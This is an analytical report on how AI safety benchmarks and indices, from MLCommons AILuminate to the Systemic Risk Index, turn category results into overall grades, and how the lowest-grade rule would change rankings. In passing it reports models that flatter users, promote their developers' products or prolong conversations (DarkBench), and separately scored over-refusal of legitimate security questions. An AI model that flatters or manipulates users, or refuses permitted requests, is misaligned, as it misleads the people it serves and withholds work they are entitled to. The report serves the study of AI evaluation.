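*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* mentions combining the seven grades by taking the most frequent, the highest or the lowest. The designers chose the lowest "to minimize the risk that we overstate the safety" of a model. Five of the 13 models were graded high risk, four moderate and four moderate-low.

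Three of the five high-risk models were high risk in every category. The other two received the same overall grade even though they were lower risk in some categories. In its report on one of these two, the anonymous System Under Test 7, MLCommons rated the model high risk on weapons, hate and violent crimes, moderate-high on nonviolent crimes and self-harm, and moderate on child sexual exploitation and sex-related crimes. MLCommons justified the overall grade by stating that "a model is only as safe as its weakest area".

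Taking the most frequent grade would also have made System 7 high risk, while taking the best would have made it moderate. Pooling all the responses would have made it moderate-high at best, and Poor on the version 1.0 scale. A high-risk grade on hate means a violation rate of at least four times the reference rate of 1.3%, or about 1,417 unsafe responses to the 27,250 hate prompts. Adding the fewest unsafe responses consistent with its other grades gives about 1,655 out of 43,090, or 3.8%, compared with a reference rate of 1.2% for all prompts together.

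MLCommons warned against treating any of these grades as real safety ratings, and it kept the models anonymous. The large number of high-risk grades also reflects which models it picked. According to the version 0.5 results page, *Benchmark for general purpose AI chat model*, MLCommons included a few older or less safety-tuned systems to see how wide a range of results the benchmark could produce.

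### Two, three or four responses

Because the reference rates were low, some grades depended on very few responses. The table converts the cut-offs into numbers of unsafe responses. These numbers are approximate because MLCommons rounded the reference rates.

| Category | Prompts | Reference rate | Most for low risk | Most for moderate-low | Fewest for high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 2,290 | 0.3% | 2 | 3 | 28 |
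| Self-harm | 1,810 | 0.9% | 1 | 8 | 66 |
| Nonviolent crimes | 2,530 | 0.7% | 2 | 8 | 71 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 2,050 | 0.9% | 2 | 9 | 74 |
| Violent crimes | 5,110 | 0.5% | 5 | 12 | 103 |
| Sex-related crimes | 2,050 | 3.0% | 2 | 30 | 246 |
| Hate | 27,250 | 1.3% | 27 | 177 | 1,417 |

The reference model gave about seven unsafe responses to the 2,290 weapons prompts, so a model with two unsafe responses was graded low risk on weapons, one with three moderate-low, and one with four moderate. Under the lowest-grade rule, the fourth unsafe response could lower the overall grade to moderate, even if every other category was low risk.

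Suppose a model would give three unsafe responses per test on average. If the responses were independent, it would give exactly three, and be graded moderate-low, only 22% of the time. It would be graded low risk 42% of the time and moderate or worse 35% of the time.

The responses were probably not independent, because the 2,290 weapons prompts came from only 110 sentence fragments, each used in about 21 versions. A model that mishandled just one fragment in four of its versions would be rated moderate.

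### What the first judge missed

Errors by the automated judge were a larger problem than one or two chance responses. Version 0.5 used Llama Guard, a safety filter from Meta, which flagged 27,045 of the 560,170 responses (4.8%) as unsafe. Three trained annotators then labeled a sample of 660 flagged and 660 unflagged responses. By majority vote, they found 54.2% of the flagged sample and 13.3% of the unflagged sample unsafe.

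Llama Guard thus judged 70.4% of the sample correctly. The paper estimates its accuracy on the full set at 85.6% by giving more weight to the unflagged responses, which were far more common, though the paper's own figures work out to 85.1%. By the same calculation, a judge that called every response safe would be right 84.7% of the time.

The calculation also implies that about 15% of all responses were unsafe, three times the share that Llama Guard flagged. This estimate is rough because MLCommons spread the sample across models and categories instead of drawing it at random. The sample was too small to measure the judge's accuracy in each category.

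If 13.3% of the responses Llama Guard left unflagged were unsafe on weapons too, it would have missed about 300 unsafe responses from the reference model while flagging seven. Even at 0.5%, it would have missed 11, more than the seven it flagged. With a judge like this, a grade boundary between three and four responses means little, whichever rule combines the categories.

### Pooling twelve categories

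insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) announced version 1.0 in English, with French, Chinese and Hindi to follow. The new version kept the seven tested categories and added defamation, intellectual property, privacy, sexual content and specialized advice. The last of these covers financial, medical, legal and voting advice given without a disclaimer.

The official version 1.0 test has 1,000 confidential prompts in each of 12 categories. The overall score is the share of all 12,000 responses that are unsafe, so each category has a weight of one twelfth, and an unsafe response about defamation counts as much as one about weapons. In version 0.5, hate had 63% of the prompts and weapons 5%, so a pooled grade would have mostly reflected responses to the hate prompts. MLCommons publishes the category grades beside the overall grade.

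*AILuminate* describes sexual content and specialized advice as contextual hazards, which may be harmless in some applications. Its standard allows users to leave such categories out when they aren't relevant, but the official test includes them all. These two categories make up a sixth of the overall score. Under the lowest-grade rule, either could determine the overall grade, even for a buyer who doesn't mind if a chatbot writes erotic stories.

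Version 1.0 also changed the reference, basing it on the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. MLCommons uses the higher of their two rates as the reference rate, separately for each category and for the overall score.

### The new cut-offs

MLCommons' individual model reports, titled *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, give the cut-offs for each category. On weapons, a model is rated Very Good up to 12.2%, Good up to 36.6%, Fair up to 73.2% and Poor above that. The reference rate is therefore about 24.4%, roughly 80 times the 0.3% in version 0.5.

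The 80-fold increase over eight months overstates any change in how dangerous models are, because the new prompts include simple deceptions, such as a user claiming to be a safety researcher, and the new judge labels many safe responses unsafe. The rule change also affects how stable the grades are. On weapons, the boundaries now fall at 122, 366 and 732 unsafe responses out of 1,000, so a single response matters only to a model right at a boundary. *AILuminate* names errors by the judge as the largest source of uncertainty its designers had observed, and warns that the resulting range for a model can span several grades. Comparison with the reference models offsets part of this uncertainty.

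For hate, the reference rate is about 11.1%, and the Fair grade starts at a violation rate of 16.7%. A model with a 20% violation rate is therefore graded Good on weapons but Fair on hate.

Applying these cut-offs to Models A, B and C, whose weapons rates are 20%, 3% and 20%, shows how the rules now differ. The individual reports don't list a cut-off for the overall score, so the calculation uses an assumed overall reference rate of 18.7%, the average of the twelve category reference rates.

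| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate | 1.85% | 3% | 20% |
| Overall grade, version 1.0 rule | Very Good | Very Good | Good |
| Lowest category grade | Good, on weapons | Very Good | Fair, on hate |

Pooling gives A and B the same grade, although A responds unsafely to 20% of weapons prompts. The lowest-grade rule gives them different grades. A and C tied when every category had the same cut-offs, but this rule also gives them different grades, because C's 20% unsafe response rate on hate is worse relative to the reference than A's 20% on weapons.

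### No published reason for the change

Neither *AILuminate* nor the MLCommons FAQ explains why MLCommons dropped the lowest-grade rule. The paper says that version 1.0 builds on feedback about version 0.5, but not whether any of that feedback concerned the rule. Its section on grading doesn't return to the earlier worry about overstating a model's safety.

The same section lists possible improvements for future versions: identifying which hazard a response actually involves, grading the severity of responses instead of calling each one safe or unsafe, or giving separate grades for different kinds of users. None of these would bring back the lowest-grade rule.

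### Regrading the version 1.0 results

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the overall grades of 15 systems in English: four are Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. None is Excellent, a grade that requires at most 12 unsafe responses out of 12,000.

The lowest-grade rule would change a system's grade only if one of its category grades is below its overall grade. MLCommons plots the category results on charts in the individual reports but leaves them out of the *AILuminate* paper. The overall grades and cut-offs don't show which systems have a lower category grade, but they limit what could change. The table again assumes an overall reference rate of 18.7%.

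| Systems | Published overall grade | Possible grade under the lowest-grade rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9b | Very Good | Very Good or Good |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Phi 3.5 MoE | Very Good | Very Good to Poor |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8b, Phi 3.5 Mini, and Ministral 8B and Mistral Large with moderation | Good | Good to Poor, but at least one stays Good |
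| Ministral 8B and Mistral Large without moderation | Fair | Fair or Poor |
| OLMo 7b | Poor | Poor |

Gemma is the only Very Good system small and open enough to be a reference model. Since the reference rate in each category is the higher of two models' rates, Gemma can't exceed it in any category, and its lowest category grade must be at least Good. The other reference model has a published grade of Good and would keep it for the same reason. OLMo would stay Poor, because a model can't average three times the reference rate without reaching three times the rate in some category. So anywhere from 0 to 13 grades could change.

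The lowest-grade rule could also change the order of the systems. For example, if Claude 3.5 Sonnet were graded Fair in a single category, it would drop from the top group to below the second reference model and every other system graded at least Good in every category. The two Mistral models are each one grade better with output moderation, a filter on their responses, but might not be under the lowest-grade rule.

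If a category is hard for every model, as privacy and impersonation was in the study by Contreras, it wouldn't necessarily lower many grades, because the reference models would do badly on it too. A system's grade would fall mainly because of weaknesses the reference models don't share.

Under the published rule, a model can do very badly in one category and still be graded Good or Very Good overall. On the same assumption, a model needs an average unsafe response rate of about 9.3% or less to be Very Good, which allows 1,122 unsafe responses in all. If 732 of them were on weapons, the model would be graded Poor there, but it would still be Very Good overall if the other eleven categories averaged no more than 3.5%. A model could respond unsafely to every weapons prompt and still be Good overall, as long as its average elsewhere was below about 21.5%. MLCommons describes Good as the minimum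 acceptable level of safety for a general-purpose chatbot given the present state of the art. A buyer who relied on that description without reading the category grades could accept such a model, though nothing suggests that any of the 15 systems has such an extreme profile.

### When pooling is stricter

The way MLCommons builds its reference can also make the overall grade worse than every category grade. Suppose there are two categories, and one reference model has violation rates of 10% and 20% while the other has 20% and 10%. The reference rate is the higher of the two models' rates, so it is 20% in each category, but it is only 15% overall because both models average 15%. A third model with a rate of 28% in both categories has 1.4 times the reference rate in each, which earns a grade of Good. Its overall rate is almost 1.9 times the reference, which earns only Fair.

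This happens when the two reference models are weak in different places. In the English results, it could lower the overall reference rate from 18.7% to as low as about 12.5%, because Gemma's overall rate is no more than half that of the other reference model. At that lower rate, Model C would be Fair under either rule. Some of the 15 systems might then get a better grade under the lowest-grade rule than under pooling, which couldn't happen if MLCommons used one reference model for everything.

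### Which version is current?

In June 2026, the MLCommons website still listed version 1.0 of the safety benchmark, with the same five grades and cut-offs. The FAQ gives the version as 1.1, covering English and French, with the same grading scale. MLCommons has also graded at least one system outside the original 15, QwQ 32B, and rated it Fair on the English cut-offs.

The French test also bases its overall grade on all the responses, but it has its own reference rates. In its French report on Llama 3.1 405B, MLCommons sets the boundary between Good and Fair on weapons at 45.2%, compared with 36.6% in English. A model that gave unsafe responses to 40% of the weapons prompts in both languages would be graded Good on weapons in French and Fair in English. Under the lowest-grade rule, that difference alone could give it a worse overall grade in English.

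A draft Chinese version of AILuminate uses the same scale. MLCommons used it to grade 15 anonymous systems, rating three Very Good, ten Good and two Fair. Its newer jailbreak benchmark also keeps AILuminate's hazard categories and grading logic.

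## Which rules do other AI safety leaderboards and indices use?

MLCommons dropped the lowest-grade rule in 2024, and seven other leaderboards and indices from 2024 to 2026 use some kind of average for their overall result.

Four of them grade how models respond to test prompts. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combines five existing benchmarks into a Stanford University leaderboard. Stanford also publishes results for AIR-Bench, which takes its categories from regulations and developers' policies. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* covers human rights, democracy, historical accuracy and socially harmful requests. EuroSafeAI also runs the Systemic Risk Index, the dashboard described in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*.

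Of the other three, Scale Labs' *Fortress* ranks models by how well their safeguards resist requests that threaten national security or public safety. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) introduced a report card that the Cloud Security Alliance, a cybersecurity nonprofit, offers to security teams choosing a model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models.

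| Name | Date | What it grades | Categories | Overall result | Category results published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | November 2024 | Model behavior | 6 risks, covered by 5 benchmarks | Equal-weight mean of the benchmarks | By benchmark only |
| FORTRESS | June 2025 | Safeguards | 3 | Mean over all prompts | Not on the leaderboard |
| RiskRubric | 2025; revision announced June 2026 | Models, and from 2026 also agents and their tool servers | 6 | Weighted score | Yes |
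| AIR-Bench on HELM | October 2025 | Model behavior | 4 | Equal-weight mean | Yes |
| Safe AI Certificate | Early 2026, preliminary | Model behavior | 4 | Equal-weight mean | Three scores per model |
| AI Safety Index | July 2026 | Company practice | 6 | Average of experts' grades | Yes |
| Systemic Risk Index | September 2026 | Model behavior | 4 | Equal-weight mean | Yes |

Four of the seven use an equal-weight mean, one pools all its prompts, one sets unequal weights, and one averages experts' grades. None uses the lowest grade, a gate or a lexicographic order across its categories. But these seven aren't a random sample. Two come from Stanford and two from EuroSafeAI. All are public, and an organization that uses pass/fail limits, as developers do for releases, may have no reason to publish a ranking. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, does set a pass/fail floor in its Minimal Standard for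 Safeguards, although *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) cautions that meeting the standard does not certify a model as secure.

Evaluators rarely explain why they average scores. Kaiyom and colleagues say that they take the mean but not why. Scale's leaderboard page, the RiskRubric announcements and the Future of Life Institute's summary of its method give no reason either. EuroSafeAI explains why readers of the Systemic Risk Index can switch between two views, but not why it weights the index's four categories equally.

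### One weak result among five

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists HELM Safety scores from November 2025, in which xAI's Grok-4 averaged 0.84 out of 1 despite scoring only 0.40 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Its other four scores were between 0.92 and 0.97. Grok-4 would have averaged 0.76 even with a zero on HarmBench.

Ranking the six listed models by their lowest score instead of their average would swap only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, which are almost tied under both rules. But the gap between GPT-5, in first place, and Grok-4, in last, would grow from 0.14 to 0.57.

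This happens because most models do well on the other four benchmarks. Five of the six models score lowest on HarmBench, which Kaiyom and colleagues call the most difficult of the five benchmarks. Stanford AIMS's catalog entry for *SimpleSafetyTests*, another of the benchmarks, marks it as saturated, which usually means that scores are too close to the maximum to separate the best models. The catalog also marks HarmBench as saturated, although the six models' HarmBench scores range from 0.40 to 0.98.

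Pooling the prompts would have hidden Grok-4's result almost completely. The original datasets contain 321 HarmBench prompts and 58,492 questions about social bias, so HarmBench would have had about 0.3% of the weight instead of 20%. Averaging by benchmark at least keeps a dataset's size from determining its weight.

HELM Safety scores models by benchmark rather than by hazard, so an evaluator can't use its scores to apply the lowest-grade rule to hazards. Four of its five benchmarks include prompts about violence, but the leaderboard has no separate score for violence. The lowest of its five scores identifies the model's worst benchmark, which may cover several kinds of harm.

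AIR-Bench has category scores. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), Grok-4 has the lowest average of eight models, 0.40, but would rise to sixth if the models were ranked by their lowest category score. Grok-4's lowest category score is 0.30, compared with 0.29 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.28 for DeepSeek R1, so the new order depends on small differences. System and operational risks is the weakest category for seven of the eight models.

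The lowest-grade rule would have a larger effect on EuroSafeAI's certificate, where 15 of the 17 graded models would drop at least one letter grade. Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent, which ranks last by average score, would move ahead of four models because its lowest score is 50 and theirs are 48 or 49.

### What FORTRESS averages and what it doesn't

FORTRESS has a narrower subject than HELM Safety. *FORTRESS* (2025) says that existing benchmarks often focus on broad risks and underrepresent national security. The benchmark's three domains are weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activities. Because it leaves out milder hazards, good results on them can't offset a bad result on weapons, although good results on fraud still can.

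Experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each prompt to check whether a response contains information someone could use to cause harm. Three language models answer the questions, and the response's risk score is the percentage of questions that get a majority of yes votes. The overall score is the average across all prompts.

Compensation therefore begins within individual prompts. Five responses that each get a yes on a fifth of their questions count as much as one response that gets a yes on every question. This is reasonable if each piece of information is dangerous by itself, but not if an attacker needs a complete plan.

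If the three domains had equal numbers of prompts, a model with an overall risk score of 13 could score as high as 39 in one of them. This maximum is much lower than in a benchmark with twelve categories. But readers of the leaderboard can't check how close any model comes to it, because Scale doesn't show domain scores there.

Scale keeps excessive refusals out of the average and ranks models only by risk. It measures these refusals separately by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic and reporting how often the model refuses the harmless prompts. Scale prints this refusal score beside the risk score, so readers can decide whether lower risk is worth the extra refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, has a lower risk score than o3 (12.96 versus 16.01) but refuses more harmless requests (21.07% versus 7.42%). HELM Safety's average, by contrast, includes a benchmark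 that partly measures excessive refusals.

### New weights for RiskRubric

RiskRubric calls its categories pillars. Catteddu (2026), in *RiskRubric Updates*, announced new weights for them.

| Pillar | 2025 weight | 2026 weight | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 25% | 20% | −5 |
| Privacy | 20% | 16% | −4 |
| Reliability | 20% | 16% | −4 |
| Safety | 15% | 16% | +1 |
| Transparency | 15% | 16% | +1 |
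| Reputation | 5% | Removed | −5 |
| Excessive agency | Not included | 16% | +16 |

The new pillar measures whether a system stays within its assigned scope. Catteddu says that staying in scope matters more as AI agents become more autonomous, and that the reputation pillar mixed a vendor's history with a model's behavior. The revised score will also vary by type of system, because a single set of weights is hard to justify when models and agents pose different risks. The Cloud Security Alliance planned to launch the new platform in the third quarter of 2026.

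If the overall score is a simple weighted sum, the revision makes poor security easier to offset. A model that scored zero on security and 100 on everything else would get 80 overall under the new weights, up from 75. If the zero were on safety instead, the model would get 84, down from 85.

The pillars also differ more in kind than hazard categories do. RiskRubric's safety pillar tests filters for harmful content, while its transparency pillar includes license terms and published information about training data. Good documentation can therefore offset weak filters. If the safety pillar gave equal weight to twelve hazards, weapons would make up only 1.3% of the overall score.

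The revision adds a confidence index that rises with the number of independent testing systems behind a score. This may help reveal a single tester's blind spots, but the index isn't an error bar, since two testers with few prompts each can both produce noisy results.

The Cloud Security Alliance also suggests checking a model against minimum thresholds on individual pillars, such as reliability and privacy, before approving it. The weighted score then serves as a summary, and each buyer decides which thresholds to apply.

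### Companies with the same weakest domain

For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven experts graded nine companies in six domains. The grades cover 37 indicators, such as whether a company protects whistleblowers, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' assessments. The published letter grades are consistent with an overall score that weights the six domains equally.

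Existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future AI, is every company's lowest-scoring domain or tied for lowest. Under the lowest-grade rule, Anthropic would fall from C+ to D+, OpenAI from C to D+, and Google DeepMind from C to D. The other six would all get an F, including Meta and Mistral, even though Meta's overall score of 1.32 is four times Mistral's 0.33.

If every company gets a low grade in a domain, that is stronger evidence of a shared weakness here than it would be on an automated test, because the experts grade against absolute standards and can see what each company has done. They judged the companies' efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate," though they may expect more in that domain than in the others. The Future of Life Institute averages the experts' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how far the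 experts disagreed.

The index also shows how averaging at several levels can reduce the weight of a single benchmark. HarmBench is one of five benchmarks in HELM Safety, which is one of nine indicators of current harms, which is one of six domains. If every level had equal weights, HarmBench would count for 1/270 of a company's overall grade. The experts can give a worrying result more weight, and they gave xAI an F for current harms.

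### The Systemic Risk Index's worst case

The Systemic Risk Index tests 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. It groups the items into the four risks that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI prioritizes: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offense; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

The researchers first run each item as published, but they leave that result out of the grade because a model may have seen the item in training. They then run four altered versions, which paraphrase the request, change its formality, frame it differently, or ask the model to reconsider its answer. A fifth version places the request in a simulated workplace, with instructions and documents.

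The average view uses the results from all five versions. The worst-case view keeps only the lowest of the five results for each item, then averages those results within each category. Both views weight the four categories equally in the overall score.

Suppose one model fails every version of every weapons item and does perfectly on everything else. Its category scores are 0, 100, 100 and 100, so its overall score is 75 in both the average and worst-case views. A second model fails exactly one of the five versions of every item. If the versions count equally, it scores 80 in the average view and zero in the worst-case view. The worst-case view therefore helps someone worried about users who rephrase a request until it works, but it is no better than the average view at exposing a model that fails a whole category.

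Scores are 14 to 37 points lower in the worst-case view than in the average view. Claude Sonnet 5 has the smallest drop, from 87.85 to 73.09, and Llama 3.1 8B has the largest, from 72.42 to 35.83. No model moves more than two places in the ranking. But Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B are practically tied in the average view, while Gemma leads by more than 14 points in the worst-case view, so Llama's safety depends much more than Gemma's on how someone phrases the request.

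Some drop is inevitable, because the lowest of several results can't be higher than their average. Even if all five versions were equally hard and a model had an independent 90% chance of responding safely to each, its average score would be 90 but its worst-case score would be 59, the percentage of the time it would respond safely to all five.

An altered request may also no longer test the same harm. A human rater compared 96 altered items with the originals and judged that 83% preserved the harm. The figure was 96% for loss of control but 67% for manipulation. A single bad rewrite can determine an item's worst-case score, but it has less effect on the average because the other versions also count.

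Readers can also choose how much a model's general capability affects its grade, using the formula

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

where s is the safety score, c is a measure of capability and w is the weight on capability. At w = 0, only safety counts. At w = 0.5, a perfectly safe model with a capability of 50 scores 70.7, while a model with a safety score of 60 and a capability of 10 scores 73.5. The less safe model ranks higher because it is less capable. That may make sense for estimating potential harm, but it would be misleading as a grade for behavior.

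### Regrading nine providers by their lowest category

The paper's overview grades nine providers. Each provider's score is within a point of the average for its models in the worst-case view, with no weight on capability. In the average view, Anthropic would score about 89 instead of 73.5. The table keeps the worst-case setting but uses the lowest of the four category scores instead of their mean.

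| Provider | Published overall grade | Lowest category | Grade by lowest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ (73.5) | Manipulation | C+ (59.8) |
| OpenAI | B (67.5) | Manipulation | C+ (55.4) |
| xAI | C+ (59.6) | Manipulation | C- (41.4) |
| Z.ai | C+ (59.3) | Manipulation | C (48.1) |
| Google | C (50.9) | Manipulation | D+ (37.4) |
| Alibaba | C (48.3) | Manipulation | D+ (39.1) |
| Meta | D+ (33.9) | Manipulation | D (31.3) |
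| DeepSeek | D (31.6) | Cyber offense | D- (23.5) |
| Mistral | F+ (17.9) | Weapons | F (9.4) |

Every provider's grade falls, but only two pairs change places. Z.ai passes xAI, which had led by 0.3 points. Alibaba passes Google by only 1.7 points, and both get a D+.

Google does better than Alibaba on weapons (60.9 to 53.6) and cyber offense (52.3 to 47.8), and the two tie on loss of control. Someone who considers weapons the most severe hazard would have little reason to accept the new order. A lexicographic rule that started with weapons would rank all nine providers in the same order as the published average.

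### A shared weakness or a harder test?

The lowest-grade rule would grade seven of the nine providers on manipulation alone. Individual benchmark scores help explain why grades in that category are so low.

The manipulation score is the mean of eleven measures, some of which are unlike requests for harmful help. In one, models rate political leaders, and the score reflects whether they favor democratic leaders over autocratic ones. All nine providers score between 40.5 and 47.9 on it, and Mistral, which is last overall, has the highest score. In another, models rate how strongly they agree with statements that indicate authoritarian values, and no provider scores above 47.8. These measures lower every provider's category score but do little to separate safe providers from unsafe ones. A score of 45 on a scale of agreement may also not be as bad as 45 on a test of whether the model helps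 with a cyberattack.

Two other measures are more like the rest of the index. SocialHarmBench uses requests for harmful social and political content, and PersuSafety uses requests to persuade someone for an unethical purpose. If the manipulation category contained only these two, Anthropic would score 88.3 and OpenAI 87.3, and it would not be the lowest category for any of the nine providers. Google would move back ahead of Alibaba, but Z.ai would still be slightly ahead of xAI.

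DarkBench does, however, provide evidence of a real shared weakness. It tests whether models flatter users, promote their developer's products or try to prolong conversations. Anthropic has the best score, only 46.3, and four providers score below 20. Excluding these results would make the category too narrow, because they measure manipulative behavior in ordinary conversations. Some of the low manipulation grade therefore reflects how the models behave, but much of it comes from the choice of measures and their scales.

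The labels are also less reliable for manipulation. Agreement between human raters and one of the two automated judges was 0.66 for manipulation, compared with 0.78 overall, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given this lower agreement and the rewrites that changed the harm, manipulation is a poor category to decide nearly every grade.

Averaging scores within a category can hide a more serious problem. Google's weapons grade is B-, but it combines a score of 97.2 on HarmBench with 24.6 on SOSBench, which tests requests for help specific enough to be useful in practice. The lowest-category rule wouldn't reveal this, because Google's manipulation score is lower than its weapons average. If the rule required a minimum score of 50 on SOSBench, only Anthropic and OpenAI would pass.

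The index excludes some measures that would distort its grades. One of these checks whether models answer legitimate security questions. Anthropic scores 54.6 on it and Mistral scores 98.8. The dashboard shows this measure separately because it tests for excessive refusals rather than the risk itself.

### Do readers understand the two views?

The researchers asked 21 people to explore the dashboard freely and then rate 13 statements from 1 to 5. Twenty gave a 4 or 5 to the statement that they understood what the score represents. Seventeen gave a 4 or 5 to the statement that they could tell whether the dashboard was showing an average or a worst case, but only 14 did for the statement that they understood how that choice could change the interpretation of a provider's ranking.

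Participants were less sure about the limits of the scores. Only 10 gave a 4 or 5 for understanding what the score does not represent, and 12 gave a 4 or 5 to the statement that the dashboard makes clear one overall score can't establish that an organization is safe.

The participants were a convenience sample, and they rated their own understanding instead of being tested on it. The study had no comparison group that saw only one score. It suggests that people can recognize which view they are seeing, but it doesn't show that offering both views leads them to better decisions.
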